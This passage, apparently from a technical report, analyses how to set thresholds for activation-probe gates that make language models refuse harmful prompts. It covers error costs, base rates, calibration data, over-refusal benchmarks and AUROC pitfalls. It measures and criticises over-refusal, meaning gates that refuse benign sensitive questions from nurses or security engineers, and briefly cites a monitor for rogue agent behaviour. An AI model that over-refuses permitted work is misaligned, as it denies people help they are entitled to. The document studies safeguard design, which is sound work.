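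Broken text can also distort measured over-refusal, because a search for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a non-refusal. In another Falcon-Mamba test by Bosco and Srinivasan, which steered every prompt, doubling the steering strength lowered measured over-refusal from 43.3% to 0%, but the share of coherent replies fell from 98.6% to 17.1%. Benign users would have been worse off despite the better score.

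The judge was much more reliable on a broader sample of replies. Two people independently labelled 300 replies, and the judge agreed with their shared verdict on 92 of the 97 that allowed a comparison (94.8%). In all five disagreements, the judge had wrongly counted the reply as a successful attack. The distortion is therefore mainly a danger at steering strengths that make the text incoherent. A developer can avoid it by first steering every prompt to find a strength that produces coherent refusals and then choosing θ based on how often the gate fires.

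### A fixed message behind the same gate

When the gate fires, a system can also return a fixed refusal message without running the model. This makes r₁ exactly 100%, leaves no steering strength to tune and cannot produce broken text. Bosco and Srinivasan compared this with gated steering on Falcon-Mamba, using the same probe and threshold for both. Both responses gave 0% attack success and 2.0% over-refusal on a standard set of benign sensitive queries. They conclude that steering itself added no protection.

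The composition formula suggests that a fixed message would make little difference on Hermes 2 Pro. At the implied firing rates, it would raise refusals of harmful prompts from 83.3% to about 85.0% and refusals of harmless prompts from 2.4% to about 2.5%. On Danube, where steering often fails to produce a refusal, refusals of harmful prompts would rise from 69.8% to about 87%, and refusals of harmless prompts from 1.8% to about 3.2%.

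The fixed message therefore looks like the better default for blocking harmful requests. It also keeps working when replies are long, because the gate checks only the prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan value steering mainly as evidence about how models represent refusal, since the same approach reduced attack success in four kinds of model.

Steering could still be useful if it did less harm than a fixed message when the gate fires on benign prompts, but the evidence for this is weak. The steered model refused 94% of those prompts. Its refusals may address the request more specifically than a fixed message does, but the comparison did not measure this. Steering can also vary in strength with the gate score, which a fixed message cannot do.

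## Choosing a threshold from error costs and base rates

A gate's scores determine which combinations of miss rate and false-alarm rate are available, and the threshold θ selects one of them. The best choice depends on how bad a miss is, how bad a false alarm is, and what fraction of prompts are harmful, none of which the scores measure.

### The cost-minimising rule

Suppose that a share p of the prompts with gate score s are harmful. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. Firing on one of these prompts has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_F, and staying off has an expected cost of p·C_M. Firing is cheaper when:

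p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to act as if one answer were true when the other is more likely. For example, a bank may sensibly decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for p is 1/101, so the gate should fire even on prompts that are almost 99% likely to be benign.

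The value of p depends partly on how common harmful prompts are. Bayes' rule separates that from what the score contributes:

p / (1 − p) = L(s) × π / (1 − π)

Here π is the base rate, the share of all prompts that are harmful. L(s) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score s is among harmful prompts than among benign ones. Combining the two formulas gives the cost-minimising rule:

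fire if L(s) > (1 − π)·C_F / (π·C_M)

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side, which is the cutoff for L(s), is 999/100, or about 10. If L(s) rises steadily with the score, the rule reduces to a single threshold θ. L(θ) is also the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. A developer should keep lowering θ while the slope is above the cutoff, because the extra hits still prevent more harm than the extra false alarms cause.

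Elkan warns that people often measure the two costs from different baselines. For a gate, each cost should be the difference in harm between firing and not firing on the same prompt, so it depends on the model. Steering the larger Qwen model, for example, added few refusals of harmful prompts, so a miss by its gate does little extra harm. Based on the refusal rates given earlier, a developer who judged harmful answers and needless refusals equally bad on both models would need a likelihood ratio about 18 times higher to fire the gate on that model than on Hermes 2 Pro.

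### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

If one in 1,000 prompts is harmful, 100,000 prompts include 100 harmful ones. A gate with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate fires on 90 of those and on 999 of the 99,900 benign prompts, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

Improving the hit rate hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the gate caught all 100 harmful prompts, that share would still be only 9%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 15%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a detector's performance.

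Published figures can look much better because they assume that harmful cases are more common. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of whether AI agents had gone rogue. The judge caught 95.4% of rogue behavior with a 5.6% false-alarm rate, and 60% of its alarms were correct at the test set's rogue rate of 8.1%. If only one case in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct at the same error rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a rate of 8%, taken from the share of user queries that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a proxy for the model behavior it studies.

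A deployer can estimate the base rate by labelling a random sample of its own traffic, but this is slow when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten harmful prompts, and that count would typically vary by about three in either direction by chance.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a needless refusal, the 90 hits above avoid 9,000 units of cost, and the 999 false alarms add 999. Acting on the same alarms would not be worthwhile if each one led to a suspended account, because C_F would be much larger.

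### An example with two bell curves

Suppose benign scores are Gaussian with mean 0, harmful scores are Gaussian with mean 2.326, and both have variance 1. The AUROC is then 0.95. A threshold θ of 2.326 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% but a hit rate of only 50%, because it equals the mean harmful score. Lowering θ to 1.645 raises the false-alarm rate to 5% and the hit rate to 75%.

Real monitors can do worse than this. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught 64% of positive cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

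For these two curves, the likelihood ratio has a simple form:

L(s) = e^(2.326s − 2.705)

The table applies the cost rule with one harmful prompt in 1,000.

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Fire when L(s) exceeds | θ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 4.13 | 4% | 0.002% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9 | 3.14 | 21% | 0.08% | 20% |
| 100 | 9.99 | 2.15 | 57% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
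| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.16 | 88% | 12% | 0.7% |

Every row uses the same gate. A deployer who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should let it trigger on almost no prompts, while one who considers a miss 1,000 times worse than a false alarm should accept refusing about one in eight benign prompts.

The rule is easy to apply with a probe whose probabilities are accurate. Elkan shows how to convert a probability learned at one base rate to another without retraining the probe, provided that only the shares of harmful and benign prompts change and the prompts within each group look the same as before. If a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts gives a prompt a 50% probability of being harmful, the corrected probability is 0.1% when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. At that base rate, with misses 100 times as costly as false alarms, the gate should fire when the probe's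 original probability is above 91%, which is a raw score of 2.3 instead of the usual zero. CAST's similarity is not a probability, so its users would have to estimate L(s) from the scores of harmful and benign prompts.

### Setting a false-alarm budget instead

The Neyman–Pearson rule needs neither costs nor a base rate. The deployer sets a limit α on the false-alarm rate and gets as many hits as possible within it:

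maximise the hit rate, subject to false-alarm rate ≤ α

With a single gate score, this means setting θ so that a share α of benign prompts score above it. In the example with two bell curves, the 1% and 5% operating points are the Neyman–Pearson solutions for those limits on the false-positive rate.

Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, recommends this approach for medical screening, where harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to quantify. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, say that putting a value on each error is sometimes "difficult or immoral". Refusal gates have the same problem, since few deployers could put a value on the harm from a hateful message or an unanswered health question.

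A budget also suits a deployer who is confident about how many refusals users will tolerate. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a safety filter to a local language setting, tracks the false-alarm rate because its developers found that false alarms badly hurt the user experience and added maintenance costs. Giving systems the same budget also makes comparisons between them fairer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared a simple input gate with a two-stage system that also reviewed some outputs. When both could refuse the same share of benign prompts, the second stage added little on the evaluation set and gave no consistent benefit on held-out prompts.

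The limit can apply to misses instead. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes this version, which caps the miss rate and then minimises false alarms. A cap on misses is harder to keep to than a false-alarm budget, though it may seem the natural choice for the most dangerous requests. It depends on the scores of harmful prompts, which attackers can change, whereas setting θ from a false-alarm budget requires only benign prompts. The false-alarm rate may still exceed the budget on new prompts, even if it was within budget on the calibration set, because a finite sample can be unrepresentative.

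The Neyman–Pearson rule and the cost rule both put a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, so every false-alarm budget implies a cost ratio. In the bell-curve example, a 1% budget puts the cutoff at L = 15. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, that cutoff is optimal when a miss is about 67 times as costly as a false alarm. A 5% budget implies that a miss is about 330 times as costly. A deployer who can't name a cost ratio can still check whether the one implied by the budget is plausible.

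That check can also show that a false-alarm budget is larger than it should be. Suppose a better gate separates the two means by 5 standard deviations. It catches 97.2% of harmful prompts at a 0.1% false-alarm rate and 99.6% at 1%. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, going from 0.1% to the full 1% budget would add about 370 false alarms for each additional harmful prompt caught. The Neyman–Pearson rule would use the full budget anyway, while the cost rule would do so only if a miss were costly enough.

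### What an F1-tuned threshold assumes

CAST's grid search uses neither rule. It maximises F1, which has no explicit costs but still implies a ratio between them. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that, with accurate probabilities, the best F1 comes from firing when the probability of harm is at least half of that best F1:

fire if p ≥ F/2

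Here F is the highest F1 that any threshold achieves. Setting F/2 equal to the cost rule's cutoff, C_F / (C_F + C_M), gives the implied cost ratio:

C_M / C_F = (2 − F) / F

If F is 0.95, the ratio is 1.05/0.95, or about 1.1, so maximising F1 on the calibration data treats a miss as only slightly worse than a false alarm. That data has equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so the corresponding cutoff on the likelihood ratio is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. A developer who keeps this threshold for traffic with one harmful prompt in 1,000 is treating a miss as about 1,100 times as costly as a false alarm (999/0.90), perhaps without realising it.

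The implied ratio rises as the gate gets worse. An F1 of 0.83 would imply a ratio of about 1,400. In the extreme case, Lipton and colleagues show that when a score carries no information, flagging everything maximises F1. On balanced data this gives an F1 of 0.67, so a useless gate would achieve a search result near 0.67.

The best F1 threshold also depends on the mix of prompts. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) writes F1 in terms of the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate A and the base rate:

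F1 = 2πH / (π(1 + H) + (1 − π)A)

For the two bell curves, maximising F1 on balanced data gives a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. Maximising it on data with one harmful prompt in 1,000 gives a hit rate of 19% and a false-alarm rate of 0.07%, and the implied cost ratio falls to about 9. Recalibrating on realistic traffic doesn't solve the problem, because θ still doesn't depend on the deployer's view of the costs.

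*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends reporting precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the hit rate separately, because false blocks and missed violations have different costs. Reporting both would at least let readers see the trade-off between the two errors.

Other automatic rules have similar built-in assumptions. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which maximises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This puts the cutoff at L = 1, which implies a cost ratio of 999 when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. The paper also sets a "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This guarantees no misses on that data, but a single unusually low-scoring prompt can determine the false-alarm rate.

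### A threshold set by explicit weights

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give a rare public example of a developer publishing the weights it assigns to different errors. They built activation probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 5 for a miss, 50 for a false alarm on ordinary benign traffic, and 2 for a false alarm on a benign security question resembling an attack.

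These weights multiply error rates, so each one combines the cost of an error with how common that kind of prompt is. Weights of 50 and 5 put the cutoff on the likelihood ratio at 10, but they don't mean that an ordinary false alarm is ten times as costly as a miss. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, they would imply that a miss is about 100 times as costly as an ordinary false alarm.

The team first gave misses a weight of 1, but far too many attacks got through. The table compares the two weights for the probe design the team selected.

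| Error measured on test prompts | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| False alarms on benign security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The change roughly halved the misses and more than tripled both kinds of false alarm. The threshold may not account for all of this, since the weights also determined which of 100 training runs the team kept. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on the false-alarm rate, much like a Neyman–Pearson budget, but found the sudden jumps in the resulting metric confusing.

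The weight of 2 on security questions affected only the overall test score. It did not affect the threshold, because the validation data contained only ordinary benign prompts and short attacks.

### Why people disagree about the costs

The cost of a miss varies widely with the request. Elkan notes that approving a fraudulent card payment costs the amount of the payment, so each transaction has its own best cutoff. The cost of missing a harmful request varies at least as much, from a request for an insult to one for help attacking a hospital's network, but no one can read that cost from the prompt.

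The harm from a false alarm also varies. A user who wanted a joke may lose a few seconds rephrasing the request, but a nurse asking about an overdose may need the answer immediately. Kramár and colleagues point out that cyberattack requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, so a gate may wrongly refuse people who are working to prevent attacks. They gave such questions a low weight, perhaps because they considered these refusals less harmful, because the questions are rarer than ordinary traffic, or both.

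*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a benign prompt goes unanswered, because users don't care which component was responsible. The undefended model refused 8 of 100 benign prompts. Adding an activation probe as the safeguard raised the number unanswered to 26. All 26 matter to users, but only the additional 18 should count as errors caused by the gate.

When information is easy to find elsewhere, misses and false refusals both cost less, so the best threshold changes only if one cost falls more than the other. Some people argue that refusing is pointless in this case because a miss costs only the additional help the model provides, which may be close to zero for facts in any textbook. But benign users can use the same textbook if the model refuses them, which lowers the cost of refusing them too. The argument is also much weaker for requests that require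 the model to write code, fix errors or adapt a method to a target.

Lee and colleagues observe that medical advice may be harmful in some contexts but essential in a medical chatbot, so the same prompt could count as a hit for one deployer and a false alarm for another. These disagreements make a precise cost ratio unrealistic. But in the bell-curve example, increasing the ratio from 100 to 1,000 raises the hit rate from 57% to 88%, so even a rough estimate can rule out many thresholds.

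### Separate thresholds by category

If severity differs by category, one threshold is unlikely to suit every category. With a separate gate for each, the cost rule uses that category's base rate and miss cost. Suppose one prompt in 100 asks for a hateful insult, and missing one is ten times as costly as a false alarm. The cutoff on the likelihood ratio is then 99/10, or about 10. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for serious help with a weapon, and a miss is 100,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the cutoff is about 1.

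If both gates had the bell-curve scores above, the insult gate would fire on 1.6% of benign prompts and the weapons gate on 12%. A deployer might well find 12% unacceptable for such a rare request. In that case, either the deployer doesn't believe the cost it assigned, or it needs a gate that separates weapons requests from benign ones much better.

Detection rates vary by category even when the threshold is the same. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested an activation probe at a threshold that gave a 3.7% false-alarm rate. The probe caught only 64.7% of plainly harmful requests, while a guard model with a 3.0% false-alarm rate caught 97.4%. On jailbreaks, the probe's detection rate was about 31 percentage points higher than the guard model's. Using the guard model for plainly harmful requests would probably cause fewer false alarms than lowering the probe's threshold for them.

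CAST already supports separate conditions, each with its own threshold, but their false alarms add up under its OR rule. A deployer who limits total false alarms has to divide that limit among the categories. The division prevents the most harm when allowing one more false alarm would prevent the same expected harm in every category. Otherwise, the deployer could prevent more harm with the same number of false alarms by allowing more in one category and fewer in another.

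Each additional threshold also needs its own data. Gao considers separate false-alarm budgets for different groups of tasks but does not claim to control them, because several groups had too few examples to calibrate or test a threshold. This shortage is likely to be worst for the most dangerous categories, since real requests are rare and developers may have only synthetic ones. Merging similar categories gives each threshold more data, but the deployer must then assign a single miss cost to requests that differ in severity.

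## Over-refusal of benign sensitive queries and the choice of calibration data

A false-alarm budget limits errors only on prompts like those in the calibration set. If a deployer sets θ for 1% false alarms on everyday instructions, and users ask about overdoses, weapons in novels or password security, the gate may fire on far more than 1% of those prompts.

### Why sensitive queries have the highest benign scores

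A 1% budget sets θ at the score that 1% of benign prompts exceed, so a few high-scoring prompts determine it. Most of these are probably benign sensitive queries, as in the earlier table of invented scores, because a gate built from harmful and ordinary prompts can respond to subject and vocabulary as well as intent.

Röttger and colleagues attribute much over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" regardless of its context. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for the words responsible by cutting refused prompts down to the smallest fragment that still triggered a refusal. For example, in a question about how to kill a Python process, the fragment was "kill", and the model answered once they replaced it with "terminate". Across six models, rewriting only these fragments led the models to answer about 86% of the XSTest prompts they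 had refused.

Those refusals came from the models themselves, but a gate reads the same kind of activations. Cao, Yang and Zhao point out in *SCANS* that the last token's activation for a safe query can already contain a safety-trained model's tendency to refuse, which makes that activation hard to distinguish from the one for an unsafe query. Their gate instead measures how the activation changes when a positive reply such as "Sure" follows the query. The system steers towards refusal when this measure is above a threshold and away from refusal when it is below.

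The system reduced over-refusal, but the remaining rate depended on the benign test set. On Llama 2 7B, it cut refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 58% to 9.2%. The same model refused 0.3% of OKTest, a set of 300 safe questions containing harmful-sounding words, and none of the harmless instructions in a more general collection. A developer who tested only on the general collection would have found no over-refusal.

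### What XSTest and OR-Bench can show

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some prompts contain words with a second, harmless meaning, as in "kill time". Others are questions about definitions, historical facts or the private details of fictional characters.

The unsafe counterparts help explain a gate's errors. A gate that fires on both "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" is probably reacting to the verb. The prompt types also show where errors are concentrated. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts (6.4%), but 13 of those 16 asked for private details about fictional characters, a type it fully refused 52% of the time.

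The XSTest paper acknowledges that the test is better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out. If a gate raises no false alarms on the 25 prompts of one type, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate for such prompts is still about 11%. The prompts are also short English questions, and some are contrived, such as one asking why white grapes should not have children.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* to be a larger and harder test. They note that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals, and that Llama 3 70B answers nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly. They had Mixtral 8x7B write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five prompts that seem harmful but are not. Three other models then acted as judges and voted on whether each prompt was safe. A prompt that failed the vote could still qualify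 if a model without safety training gave it an answer that the judges considered safe.

This produced 80,000 prompts, enough to compare refusal rates across categories. The researchers also selected a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused, so refusal rates on this subset are a poor guide to ordinary use. Claude 2.1, for example, refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. Because the researchers selected the subset using models' refusals rather than gate scores, it may also leave out the benign prompts that are hardest for a particular gate.

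Mixtral wrote both OR-Bench's benign prompts and the harmful prompts that Lee and colleagues used to build CAST's gate. If the gate had learned to recognise Mixtral's style, it would probably fire on the benign prompts too, whatever their subject.

Many prompts in the hard subset may not be benign. In a calculation by Cui and colleagues, about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their model vote are harmful. But when Zhou and colleagues had three experts relabel 150 prompts from the hard subset, the reported error rates imply that the experts judged 56 (37%) harmful. How the subset was selected may explain much of the difference. At a 1.8% error rate, 80,000 prompts would include about 1,440 harmful ones, more than the total number of prompts in the hard subset, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than benign ones.

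Some apparent over-refusals are therefore correct refusals. GPT-5 refused 66% of the hard subset in Zhou and colleagues' tests. If 37% of the subset is harmful and GPT-5 refused all of that, it still refused about 46% of the benign prompts. Mislabelling would then account for only part of its apparent over-refusal.

### Taking a threshold from curated prompts to real users

Neither benchmark measures how often a gate will fire on everyday traffic. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied those thresholds to benign prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, 500 from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat.

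The comparison covers five detectors on four models. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, and a linear probe is trained on the same prompts. GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model's parameters. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. Windowed perplexity, a simple baseline, measures how improbable stretches of the text are. The table gives false-alarm rates on ToxicChat.

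| Detector, set for 5% on Dolly | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's rate was 2.3 to 5.4 times its budget. Nineteen of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5% on each of ToxicChat and WildChat.

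The small calibration set does not explain this. With 200 prompts, a 5% threshold depends on about the ten highest scores, so a few unusual prompts can move it. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the measured rate above about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. When they calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, the false-alarm rate also stayed below the rate from the Dolly threshold.

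The difference arose because Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold that only 5% of Dolly prompts exceeded was too low for real traffic. For MTK and the probe, this may be partly because other Dolly prompts made up 300 of their 800 benign reference examples. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity did not use Dolly as reference data, and they usually exceeded the budget too. MTK and the probe also had 200 OR-Bench prompts among their benign references, but these difficult examples did not make the Dolly threshold suitable for real users.

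Some of these alarms may have been correct, since WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically. Removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak barely changed the WildChat results, although it would not have removed every mislabelled prompt.

Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detectors also caught fewer jailbreaks on average. MTK's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3, and the probe's fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The size of the drop varied widely between attack families.

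Recalibration did not make these detectors worse at separating attacks from benign prompts. Before recalibration, MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 but also flagged 23.6% of benign ToxicChat prompts, so its recalibrated detection rate of 57.0% is more realistic for a deployer who can accept a 5% false-positive rate. For HiddenDetect on Mistral, the threshold set on Dolly was instead too high for ToxicChat, and recalibration raised detection from 3.7% to 9.4%.

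Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either one, though still imperfectly. For a deployer with no traffic of its own, public datasets of real conversations are therefore a better starting point than curated instructions. Once the service is running, the deployer should check the threshold on its own users' prompts and recheck it after model updates, which can change the scores.

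### Adding hard benign prompts to training

Calibrating θ can only move the operating point along a gate's existing ROC curve. Training the gate on hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, can improve the curve by lowering the scores of these benign prompts.

Bosco and Srinivasan trained their gate with XSTest's benign sensitive queries as hard negatives. The gate added no over-refusal on queries of that kind, but it fired on 21% of OR-Bench's hard subset, where over-refusal rose from the model's usual 32.5% to 46.3%.

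Most of these alarms fell on prompts that the model would have answered. When a fixed refusal message replaced steering, over-refusal was 47.5%, 15 percentage points above the usual rate. Therefore, about 15 of every 21 alarms blocked an answer, and the model would have refused the other six anyway.

Because the labels are in doubt, the 21% may not be an accurate false-alarm rate. If 37% of the prompts were harmful, the rate on the benign ones could be from zero (if every alarm was on a harmful prompt) to 33% (if none was). The researchers also did not choose the threshold θ to meet a false-alarm budget, so a higher θ might reduce the rate.

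Training on some kinds of hard negatives may not help much with other kinds. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe on all but one XSTest category, tested it on the omitted category, and repeated this for different categories. The AUROC averaged 0.95 but fell to 0.78 for prompts about discrimination. A developer can run a similar test by keeping whole subjects out of training, which shows more than holding back a few prompts from each.

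Their clearest success was with jailbreak templates, the standard wording people put around harmful requests. Benign requests can also appear in these templates, for instance when someone reuses a role-play prompt found online. A probe trained only on plain prompts fired on 78% of benign sensitive queries in templates on Falcon-Mamba and 100% on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, because it had learned to treat the template as a sign of harm. Adding benign prompts in templates to the training data cut the rate to zero on all three models, and the probe still fired on every harmful prompt in a template.

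The same remedy worked at only one of the two places where they read activations in Zamba2, a model that combines attention with a running state. At the other, the retrained probe still fired on every benign prompt placed in a template. The researchers concluded that a linear probe cannot distinguish such prompts from harmful ones using the activations at that location, so they had no usable gate there.

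### How a 1% average can hide a 20% rate

Even a threshold set on real traffic can treat some users much worse than others. Suppose 3% of benign prompts are sensitive queries and the gate fires on 20% of them. If the overall false-alarm rate is 1%, the rate r on all other benign prompts follows from:

0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × r = 1%

This gives r = 0.41%. Of 100,000 benign prompts, 3,000 are sensitive and cause 600 false alarms, while the other 97,000 cause 400. The sensitive queries make up 3% of the prompts but 60% of the false alarms.

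The burden is even heavier if the same people send most of the sensitive queries. A nurse, a security engineer or a crime novelist may send several a day. If false alarms occur independently, a user who sends ten sensitive queries has an 89% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 4% for ten ordinary prompts.

Over-refusal rates can also differ among sensitive subjects. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Cui and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B refused 90% of prompts about self-harm but only 33% of those about sexual content. That model had no gate, but the results show that a single average can miss large differences between subjects.

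A developer learns little about small groups from a calibration set drawn from traffic unless the set is very large. A random sample of 1,000 benign prompts would contain about 30 sensitive ones, of which about six would be false alarms in this example. To learn more with the same labelling effort, the developer can label 500 ordinary and 500 sensitive prompts, measure each group's false-alarm rate, and weight the two rates by 97% and 3% to estimate the overall rate. The developer can estimate these weights by sorting a random sample of traffic by subject.

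### Traffic, hard prompts or separate groups

We can compare these choices by extending the earlier two-bell-curve example. Suppose ordinary benign scores have mean 0, sensitive benign scores have mean 1.8, and harmful scores have mean 2.326, all with variance 1. As before, sensitive queries make up 3% of benign prompts. In the last row, training on hard negatives has lowered the sensitive benign mean to 1.0 without affecting the other scores.

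| How the developer sets θ | θ | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, sensitive | False alarms, overall | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on ordinary prompts | 2.33 | 1% | 30% | 1.9% | 50% |
| 1% on traffic | 2.64 | 0.4% | 20% | 1% | 38% |
| 5% on sensitive queries | 3.45 | 0.03% | 5% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 1% on traffic, after training on hard negatives | 2.41 | 0.8% | 8% | 1% | 46% |

Calibrating on ordinary prompts gives the highest hit rate, but only because it allows almost twice the intended number of false alarms. Calibrating on traffic keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 1% but refuses one in five sensitive queries. Calibrating on sensitive queries protects the people who send them but misses 87% of harmful prompts. Hard benign prompts are more useful in training, where they reduce false alarms on sensitive queries and allow a lower threshold, which catches more harmful prompts.

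A developer could equalize the false-alarm rates at 1% by setting a separate threshold for each group, but the system would have to assign each prompt to a group before knowing whether it was harmful. If it sorted prompts by subject, most harmful ones would go in the sensitive group, where a 1% false-alarm rate requires θ = 4.13. At that threshold, the system would detect about 4% of the harmful prompts in the group.

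The cost rule can give the opposite result, because harmful prompts are more common on sensitive subjects. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and all the harmful ones concern sensitive subjects, there is about one harmful prompt for every 30 benign prompts on those subjects. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule makes the gate fire on about 98% of benign sensitive queries. If a miss is only ten times as bad, because refusing a nurse's question does more harm than first assumed, the gate should fire on only about 1% of them. The result changes so sharply because the scores barely separate benign sensitive queries from harmful ones, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

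Separate thresholds make more sense when the groups depend on something other than the prompt. For example, a hospital could use a higher threshold for medical questions from verified staff without changing the threshold for the public. The hospital would still need benign prompts from staff to calibrate the higher threshold, and the detector would miss more harmful prompts if someone misused a staff account.

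For a general service, the best default is to set one threshold using benign prompts from traffic and to limit the false-alarm rate separately for each important kind of sensitive query. If the threshold meets the overall budget but breaks one of those limits, the developer can raise θ and accept more misses, or keep θ and try to improve the gate with hard negatives. The prompts used to check the limits should come from outside the training data. People who know the subject should check their labels, because wrong labels may lead the developer to raise θ to let through prompts that the gate was right to stop.

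## Why a high AUROC can hide poor detection at the working threshold

Papers often compare gates by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. A deployer who can refuse at most 1% or 5% of benign prompts needs to know what share of harmful prompts the gate catches at that false-alarm rate, and this share can differ greatly between gates with the same AUROC.

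### What the area averages over

Write H(A) for the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of A. As *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022) sets out, the AUROC is the integral of the ROC curve over every false-alarm rate:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ H(A) dA

The AUROC is therefore the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates, with equal weight on each. False-alarm rates below 5% can contribute at most 0.05 to it, while rates above 50%, at which the gate would fire on most benign prompts, can contribute up to 0.5.

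The table compares three invented gates, each with an AUROC of 0.95. The first is the earlier two-bell-curve example.

| How the scores are arranged | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 10% false alarms | Average hit rate from 0% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves | 50% | 85% | 60% |
| 90% of harmful prompts outscore every benign one; the rest score like benign ones | 90% | 91% | 90% |
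| Every harmful prompt scores just below the top 5% of benign ones | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column is based on the partial AUROC, the area under the curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing this area by that rate gives the average hit rate over the range. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) points out that the area can include stretches where the hit rate is too low to be useful, and that these stretches can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. It proposes counting only the area where the hit rate is also above a set minimum.

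A partial AUROC still averages over a range of thresholds, while a deployed gate runs at only one. The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is easier to interpret, but measuring it requires enough benign prompts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives no hit rate at 1% false alarms for test sets with fewer than 100 negative examples, because a single false alarm would exceed 1%.

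A gate with a higher AUROC can detect less at the working threshold. Gao trained a monitor to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request. Training it to maximise the partial AUROC up to a 10% false-alarm rate lowered the full AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but raised detection at the 10% budget from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on data whose results Gao had already seen, and in a version aimed at the 5% budget, detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%.

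### A measure with no threshold in it

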